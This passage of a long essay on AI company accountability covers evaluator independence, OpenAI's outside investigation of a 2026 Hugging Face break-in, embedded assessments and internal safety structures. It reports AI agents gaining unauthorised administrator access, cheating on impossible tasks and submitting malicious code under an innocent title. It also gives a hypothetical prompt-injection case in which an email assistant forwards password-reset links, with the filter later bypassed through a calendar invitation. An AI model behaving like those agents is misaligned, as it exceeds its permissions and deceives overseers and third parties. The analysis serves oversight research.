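| Air Canada's chatbot misstated the refund rule | Yes | Regular checks against the airline's own policy |
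| Air Canada refused to pay after seeing the screenshot | No | A complaints employee with authority to pay |

Better models would have prevented some of the most direct causes of harm, including the only one that a tribunal has ruled on, which is a good reason to work on the model. Some of the other answers are also not a firm "no". For example, a more capable monitoring model might have assessed Van Rootselaar's conversations more accurately and given the people who wanted to call the police a stronger case, though they would still have needed a manager to agree.

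The Air Canada case was the cheapest to fix. Before the airline refused to pay, its employee had seen the screenshot and admitted the mistake. A better chatbot would have prevented the problem, but once it had happened, Moffatt only needed someone at the airline with authority to refund a few hundred dollars.

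## How independent are the outside evaluators?

OpenAI and xAI wrote the main public accounts of their own failures. External evaluators could check these accounts, as long as the company doesn't influence their findings. METR and Transluce, two nonprofits that have agreed to work inside OpenAI, take no fee from it, and METR has published unflattering findings about its models. But OpenAI chose them, decided what they could examine and kept some control over what they could publish. Their work has also mostly been about models, so outsiders still know little about how warnings are passed on inside the company.

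### Five questions about independence

How far an evaluator is free of the company depends on five questions:

- Who selects the evaluator? A company with a free choice can avoid anyone who has criticised it.
- Who pays? An evaluator who lives on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy.
- Who sets the scope, meaning the questions, systems and dates that the evaluator may examine?
- What access does the evaluator get? Someone who can't read the logs has to trust whoever describes them.
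- Who controls publication? By deleting a few findings, a company can make an honest report misleading.

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. An unpaid evaluator may see only the files the company selects, while a well-paid accountant may have the legal right to inspect any file.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such terms change what auditors report comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Many polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

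The researchers enrolled 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned more if their readings were accurate.

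Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. Plants audited under the new system also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

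An invented example shows why the changes work better together. Suppose a plant's future business is worth 100 to an auditor, and honestly reporting a violation lowers the chance of keeping it from 90% to 40%. Honesty then costs the auditor 50 on average. If engineers recheck one report in five, and an auditor caught lying loses business worth 100, a lie costs 20 on average, so lying is still more profitable. Random assignment removes the cost of honesty because the plant can no longer reward or punish the auditor. Even a fairly small risk of a recheck is then enough to deter lying. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

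The incentive carries over to AI better than the remedy does. An evaluator who charges nothing still needs the next invitation, and a company can withhold that as easily as a plant can drop an auditor. The more likely problem with AI evaluators is that they truthfully answer a question the company chose. Nothing suggests that they invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors did.

Evaluations of organisational safety are also harder to recheck than pollution audits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but nobody has set a limit for how long a warning may take to reach an executive. The plants also had a reason to clean up, because the regulator received the audit reports and could shut plants down. The experiment is good evidence for changing who picks and pays evaluators, but it doesn't show that AI companies would become safer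 if nobody had the power to act on the findings.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best documented case in AI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried it out. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

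OpenAI invited the evaluators, who took no payment but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. This left them dependent on OpenAI, which also decided how fast they could use the models and raised that limit tenfold between their first visit and their last.

The scope was narrow in both dates and subject. OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, explaining that an agent had first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the software server, on 26 June. This left out the message board that staff had noticed in May. The period included the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but the agreement ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. The three evaluators could therefore trace what hundreds of agents did after the restart, but finding out who had approved the restart wasn't part of their job.

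The outside evaluators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, all about the models, the agents' behaviour or the test. OpenAI asked for one of these, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. METR had earlier proposed that investigators of such incidents also ask how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern, but the seven questions included neither.

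Access improved as the work went on. For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that will overrepresent agents that took part in the break-in. They pointed out this limitation, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The fuller data let them correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a large project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

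OpenAI deserves credit for giving the investigators more access than the single two-day visit it had originally planned, and for letting them question nine of its researchers in some depth. But the extra access depended on the company's goodwill, and if OpenAI had refused, the investigators could only have described the gap in what they had seen.

The outside evaluators could not use the main model behind the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant no outsider could test how readily the model would do the same again. The evaluators also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so they had to ask for each new set of data.

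Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because most transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). The same OpenAI model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies, but say they might have missed some. A rival company's model could have repeated some of the analysis, although OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

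OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the confidential version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. In return, they could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation, and they stated that it had not. This statement is valuable because it helps readers judge how much the cuts matter.

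METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the three investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from allowing similar investigations. They admit in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Gujarat's auditors faced a cruder form of the same pressure but, unlike METR, did not disclose it.

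The investigators hadn't read OpenAI's technical report before it came out and hadn't agreed to confirm its claims, so their work doesn't corroborate the report's account of the three warnings.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for evaluators who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee, including to its systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

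Anthropic hosted the first pilot in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a continuing arrangement. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

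In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms fall some way short of Altman's promise. Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Question | METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | Transluce, six weeks from December 2026 |
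|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | OpenAI invited them | OpenAI agreed to the pilot and must approve each person |
| Who pays? | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What scope? | Seven questions about one incident | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| What access? | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
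| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term, because the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full findings, but it couldn't tell the public or Hugging Face. The committee is a real forum in Bovens's sense, so it would have the standing to question executives about the finding.

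Other terms give the evaluators more independence. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the committee. It also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR may set its own priorities within its first assignment, a study of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had tested OpenAI's monitoring systems earlier in the autumn, and the two have provisionally agreed on another round.

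Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms of this arrangement show how a company can control evaluators' conversations as well as their access to files. OpenAI approves a list of employees the evaluators may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined.

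Suppose an on-call engineer wants to tell an assessor that she tried to stop a test and a manager overruled her. If she isn't on the list, OpenAI hears about the conversation before it properly begins. If she is, OpenAI must confirm her story before the assessor can publish it, unless a log or a message proves it independently. The confirmation requirement is a reasonable guard against faulty memories and gossip published as fact, but it also makes it harder to publish information that tends to exist only in people's heads.

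Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal chat. Staff discuss problems there before anyone writes a formal document. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had given protection "against blind spots" as a reason for inviting outsiders, and reading casual conversation is one of the better ways to find blind spots.

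OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. According to NPR, Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. That seems true of the tools and models. Mowshowitz considers all four groups credible and welcomes the programme, but he is right that, on the published terms, it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

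Anthropic has made a stronger promise than OpenAI, since its arrangement is meant to continue indefinitely. But its March pilot was no broader than OpenAI's and involved only one evaluator and part of one monitoring system. Like OpenAI, Anthropic decides which evaluators to invite. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own model development, which NPR says alarmed some people in the field. This suggests that an evaluator can publish something awkward about Anthropic and still work with it, but a few months is too short to be sure.

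### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

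The researchers give a different account. Korbak was a point of contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from whatever he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety" over its short-term interests.

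*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds some details from the researchers' side. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still read because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators, though the timing may be a coincidence. The three writers say they help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

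We can't tell from the public evidence who is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who leaks trade secrets, even to an evaluator, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for helping an investigation it had invited.

The effect on evaluators may be much the same either way. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. An employee who doesn't know which disclosure led to Korbak's dismissal will probably tell the next assessor less. OpenAI's list of approved contacts could help a little, because people on it at least know they may talk. Publishing the rule the three broke, without personal details, would help more.

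### Four levels of assurance

Companies and outside evaluators still negotiate terms for each visit. Brundage and colleagues want to replace this with regular audits to a common standard. In their review of outside assessment as of December 2025, they found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Companies sometimes didn't name their evaluators, and evaluators paid little attention to safety culture or to how a company manages risk.

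Such evaluators are prone to what the proposal calls an abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company has its main product under control but not examine an internal research model with wider permissions. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened six months after the proposal came out, closely fits this description.

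The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | How far they rely on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Heavily |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internals, test logs, escalation logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Less, because they repeat some of the company's tests |
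| 3, high | Several years | The full internals of all models, and any other area of concern | Little, and they look for deliberate deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All systems, computing hardware and governance | Hardly at all, because they can rule out significant deception |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 need methods that don't exist yet, such as reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing.

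OpenAI's pilots don't match any one level of this scheme. In August the investigators read unredacted transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which goes beyond level 1 in some respects, but they stayed for only six days. Apollo's four months would be long enough for level 2. The clearest difference between the pilots and level 2 is in access to organisational evidence. OpenAI's list of what assessors may access includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers and engineers. It doesn't mention escalation logs or records of who approved a decision, which auditors would need to explain the restart of 7 July.

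The proposal would also use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and would require a waiting period for people moving between companies and auditors. Brundage and colleagues want urgent research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They point to Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting scandals showed the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, so the danger is at least as great. Finally, they want a public-interest body to inspect the auditors, which would serve the same purpose as Gujarat's rechecks, and to withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A similar body does this for American accountants.

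Charnock and colleagues have more immediate suggestions. They want assessors to stay permanently and publish at least every three months, and a company that denies them information to have to explain why. A named senior employee should answer for what the company does about the assessors' recommendations. Assessors should also check whether staff review and escalate the alerts that monitoring systems raise. This modest addition to a technical assessment would examine part of the escalation path.

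### Secrets, skills and loyalties

Companies have good reasons to worry about letting outsiders in. An embedded evaluator may learn how to train a better model or break into the company's network. She may also find evidence of wrongdoing, and a court could order her to hand over her notes. This is a concern for OpenAI, which already faces lawsuits and a subpoena. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, supervised work, limits on what evaluators can take out of the building, and agreed procedures for legal demands. Banks, nuclear plants and drug factories have long accepted on-site inspectors.

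Secrecy is a better reason to redact a report than to withhold evidence from the evaluator. Redaction can be quite precise. In the August investigation, OpenAI had the investigators replace part of one agent's name because the original would have revealed confidential information. A blanket ban on publishing results about internal models is much less precise. OpenAI could instead let Transluce publish a general conclusion about such a model without describing how it works.

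A shortage of experts is a more serious obstacle to copying Gujarat. Random assignment works if auditors are interchangeable, but Goodfire and Apollo have different skills, so a lottery between them would make little sense. A central fund could still choose and pay evaluators without a lottery. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists to do the audits themselves, so they prefer private auditors under public supervision, with teams drawn from several organisations where necessary.

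The shortage of evaluators may also be mainly a shortage of people who can assess models. Few people can analyse a frontier model's reasoning, but aviation accident investigators already have the skills to read an escalation log and interview the engineer who was on call. They would need help with the technical details, but they could come from outside the small group of organisations that now assess models.

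The people in that group have ties of their own. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks the work looks much like a contractor's. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the auditing proposal with Brundage, and their organisations could expect more work if companies adopted it. These ties don't make their findings wrong, but readers should know about them.

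Evaluators' independence depends on their opinions as well as their finances. Judging by their assignments, they seem to share the research interests of the companies' own alignment researchers. All four of OpenAI's first embedded assessments concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring, and none examines how managers respond to a warning. An executive might instead suspect evaluators of looking for evidence that people will lose control of advanced AI, since many of them probably entered the field because they fear this, but that bias seems less likely to me.

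All auditors have opinions about AI, so having a second team with different assumptions repeat part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would be more practical than looking for neutral auditors. For the August investigation, only people whom OpenAI allows to read the transcripts could repeat the work.

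## Which internal structures give a warning force, and do they work?

An outside evaluator can report a danger, but usually only someone inside the company can stop the work that day. A warning has force when it obliges somebody to act, or at least to explain why they won't. Older industries have tried to give warnings this force through a few internal structures, and AI developers have copied parts of them. The best direct evidence that any of these structures works at an AI company is testimony that a committee of OpenAI's board has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Most of the other evidence comes from accidents and studies in other industries, and it shows more about how such structures fail than about how often they succeed.

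### Who can say no, and who checks

Many banks organise their risk management in three lines of defence. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) describes how an AI company could do the same. The people who build and launch products form the first line and are responsible for the risks. Risk staff in the second line advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of the other two and report to the board.

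Making someone responsible for a risk means little unless the company has named who decides. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that depend on it, so the board knows whom to question if a launch goes wrong. The policy's procedure doesn't cover what happens if the two disagree.

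A second line works only if its staff don't depend on the people they challenge, so it shouldn't report to the head of product. No AI developer offers a clear example. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they graded had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management. Nvidia came closest, with risk teams that it says have "the authority and expertise to intervene", but their exact roles are unclear. Stelling and colleagues also couldn't tell whether Anthropic's officer belongs to the first line or the second. The difference matters because someone who approves a launch is poorly placed to criticise it independently. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group challenges management, but only as an adviser.

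Internal auditors check whether all this happens in practice. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out a process for auditing an AI system before release. The auditors decide what to examine, map who is involved, collect the documents, test the system, and weigh the results against the company's stated principles. Microsoft's safety framework is subject to "independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft their highest mark for internal audit, but it was only 50%, because the framework doesn't specify whether auditors judge the risks themselves or only check that staff followed procedure.

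OpenAI has the best-known board committee with the power to delay a release. In 2024 the company announced that its Safety and Security Committee would, with the full board, have the authority to hold back a release until safety concerns were addressed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, put it more weakly in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), saying that it could "request delays of model releases". Management can refuse a request but not an order, although the difference may not matter if management always agrees.

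So far OpenAI seems to have agreed to the committee's requests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were, how long they were delayed or what changed in the meantime.

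The committee has weaknesses. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. In 2025 all its members except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they oversee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. OpenAI has not published how broadly it interprets "safety and security", so it is unclear whether the committee could have stopped an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the early warnings.

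The remaining structure is a protected channel, which lets staff report a concern without going through their manager. Anthropic promised anonymous reporting in 2025, and its current policy also lets employees choose who receives a report of a possible breach. One of the recipients must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and must hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted risk reports, so they could notice if the public version were misleading.

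The channel is for breaches of the policy, however, so an engineer who sees something dangerous that breaks no rule may not know whether she can use it. Anthropic partly dealt with this in early 2026 by adding a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations, according to its record of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

### Two days before launch

To see what a separate reporting line adds, suppose a company plans to launch an email assistant on Thursday. On Tuesday, a tester finds that the assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in incoming emails. In 6 of 50 trials, it forwards a customer's password-reset link to a stranger.

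In company A, the head of safety reports to the head of product. The tester tells the head of safety, who tells the head of product before lunch. Engineers build a filter by Wednesday evening, and it stops all six known attacks. The head of safety asks for another week to look for others. The head of product is worried about a competitor's launch and has an advertising campaign starting on Thursday, so he decides to launch and keep watch. Someone marks the problem "mitigated" in the launch record. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, and the warning reached the head of product quickly. The chief executive hears about it, if at all, as a problem the team has solved.

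In company B, a board committee appoints the head of risk and sets her pay. Under the company's rules, a finding she rates as severe blocks the launch until she closes it or the committee overrules her. She reports such a finding to the head of product and the committee's chair on Tuesday afternoon. The engineers build the same filter, and in a call on Wednesday evening the head of product argues for launching on time. A committee member asks whether anyone has tried attacks that the filter's author hadn't seen. Nobody has, so the launch moves to the following Wednesday. Over the weekend, testers get past the filter with an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation, and the engineers remove the assistant's ability to forward such links.

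The head of product in company A may have calculated correctly. Suppose a week's delay costs the company $2 million, and launching on time carries a 10% chance that criminals will exploit the flaw. An attack would cost the company $10 million and its customers another $40 million.

| Whose losses count | Expected loss from launching on time | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 10% × $10 million = $1 million | $2 million | Launch |
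| The company's and its customers' | 10% × $50 million = $5 million | $2 million | Wait |

A committee that considered only the company's losses would therefore agree with the head of product. Independence from product helps only if the committee also has a duty to people outside the company. OpenAI's directors have something like this duty. Not For Private Gain explains that they may consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity when they decide on safety and security.

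Company B can also fail. If the tester's manager rates her finding as moderate, the committee won't hear about it unless she has a protected channel to go around him. The committee's members have other jobs and may be hard to reach on a Wednesday evening, or may know only what the head of product tells them. Some severe ratings will be false alarms. After three pointless delays, the product team may start showing its work to the testers as late as possible, and the head of risk may hesitate to use the rating again.

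### Challenger and the 737 MAX

In company A, the warning reached the right person and changed very little. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts the same problem before the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching the next morning. They feared that the below-freezing temperatures in the forecast would cause the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints to fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

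The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from this case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers had seen and openly documented damage to O-rings on earlier flights. Because each of those shuttles came back, people gradually came to accept the damage. The launch schedule had slipped several times, and although NASA had once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, anyone who wanted to stop a flight now had to show that it was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the managers were competent, sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and were not weighing lives against the schedule.

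A run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96^24). So nobody could tell from the record alone whether the shuttle was fairly safe or very dangerous. The record was also weak evidence about a launch in unusually cold weather.

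If Vaughan is right, a protected channel would have done little to save *Challenger*, because the engineers did speak up and the right people heard them. They needed a rule that an unanswered objection stops the launch. But at OpenAI, some of the people who handled the July 2026 incident hadn't heard what their colleagues knew. That is closer to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where, according to Barkett and colleagues, operators had got used to handling anomalies informally and the relevant information never reached people who could act on it.

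The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the people who check a product depend on the company that makes it. Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus, so it put larger engines on an old design. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down to compensate. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then caused two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

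Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Barkett and colleagues report that a congressional investigation found FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the process. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had also argued that the software's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences.

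The MAX fits Vaughan's theory less well than *Challenger* does. It had been in service for less than a year and a half before the first crash, so people didn't have a long series of flights in which to get used to a visible fault. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode them. That sounds more like a deliberate trade-off, which is the explanation Vaughan's theory was meant to replace. The case is better evidence about weak oversight than about Vaughan's theory.

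### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind these disasters and argue that all of them now operate at AI developers:

- production pressure, which makes safety work seem like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution;
- false assurance from prior success, as when a company treats one model's uneventful release as evidence about the next;
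- structural secrecy, meaning that the ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it;
- the erosion of independent oversight, since developers write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

They conclude that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. This is plausible, but their evidence that it is happening is mostly circumstantial, as they acknowledge. The departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety frameworks are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also studied disasters, so their cases can't show how many organisations faced the same pressures without an accident.

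One proposed test distinguishes a company that is learning from one that is drifting. If it is learning, its policy should change when it gets new information about safety, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves and make the policy more permissive.

Anthropic's record is mixed. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished some tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. Although changing a rule after breaking it looks like drift, Anthropic reported the lapse itself and gave a safety reason for the change, explaining that the short interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause on its own, explaining that a pause might let less careful rivals set the pace. By the proposed test,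 that is drift, however good the argument. Two months later it strengthened a check on itself by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The test is useful for single revisions but probably can't classify a whole company. It also misses changes in practice, since a company might start to ignore a type of alert without changing its policy.

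### What other industries can measure

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that reported the normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review shows that the pattern is widespread, but it was qualitative and gives no estimate of how much any structure reduces accidents.

Studies of safety climate come closer. Safety climate is how much workers believe their organisation values safety, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) pooled such studies in *Safety Climate and Injuries* and found that workplaces with a better climate had fewer injuries. Of the aspects they examined, workers' belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

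But they also found that past injuries predicted the climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Part of the correlation may therefore exist because people who have seen a colleague get hurt think less of their managers. A third factor, such as profitability, could also affect both, since a profitable company can afford better machines and friendlier supervisors. And a correlation of, say, −0.3 would explain only 9% of the variation in injury rates. The evidence is also harder to apply to AI, because falls and cuts are common enough to count, whereas the accidents that worry AI developers most are rare or haven't happened yet. A company that is good at preventing falls and cuts could still be bad at preventing those accidents.

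The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, according to its 2003 testimony to Congress. It then started SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the work that keeps water out of the hull. SUBSAFE separates the managers responsible for a submarine's schedule from the engineers who set its technical requirements and the staff who check compliance. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion*, in 1968. Kroll and colleagues count the *Scorpion* as covered by the programme, while the Navy says it had not yet certified the submarine. Both agree that the Navy had cut short safety work on the *Scorpion* to get it back to sea.

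This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and submarines and their crews improved in other ways after 1963. Still, the drop is large, and the one loss followed an exemption from the rules. Together, these facts are reasonable evidence that separate authority can work for decades when an organisation defines the danger narrowly and can inspect every valve and weld.

### Does it all turn into paperwork?

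The main objection to such structures is that a company will fill in the forms without reducing the danger. Kroll and colleagues favour many of the structures but take this objection seriously. They quote the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" to describe documentation that nobody uses to make decisions. Keeping many irrelevant records can be worse than keeping none, because they hide the few that matter. Kroll and colleagues also cite research on employers that did the minimum needed to comply with sexual harassment rules, which gave them the symbols of compliance without necessarily reducing harassment.

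Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department of the kind that most AI developers lack. The department's stress test showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the bank responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, suffered a run on its deposits and collapsed. Having a risk department that ran the right test and got the right result was not enough, because the bank didn't want to hear anything that threatened its growth.

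Appointing an official critic has similar limits. In experiments on teams, people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when their teammates knew the dissent wasn't sincere. This is one reason Kroll and colleagues want critics to have real influence over decisions. They don't think a good culture can replace that influence. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the objection holds depends on the organisation having agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive, "rather than relitigating the issue each time".

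They also describe a structure that meets this condition fairly well, the error budget, which engineers already often use to keep large websites running. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up those minutes, the product team must stop launching new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. The engineers don't have to win an argument about each launch, because the executives agreed to the rule in advance.

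The error budget works partly because reliability helps sell the product, so the company was only protecting its long-term interest from its short-term one. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with both interests, outside pressure, such as regulation, is needed. Dangerous behaviour is also harder to count than minutes of downtime. But an AI developer could count something else, such as serious findings left unresolved past their deadline, and suspend launches when there are too many. Teams would then have a reason to rate their findings as less serious, so someone outside the team would have to set the ratings.

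The objection therefore counts against some structures more than others. The yearly outside review of procedure that Anthropic commissions could easily become a formality. A rule that stops a launch by default is harder to reduce to one, because somebody has to break it or override it visibly. Outsiders could judge whether a structure was a formality if companies published how often it had delayed something and how often executives had overruled it. Kolter's two requests are a start, but we can't tell whether two is a lot without knowing how many models the committee reviewed.

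### How far aviation is a guide

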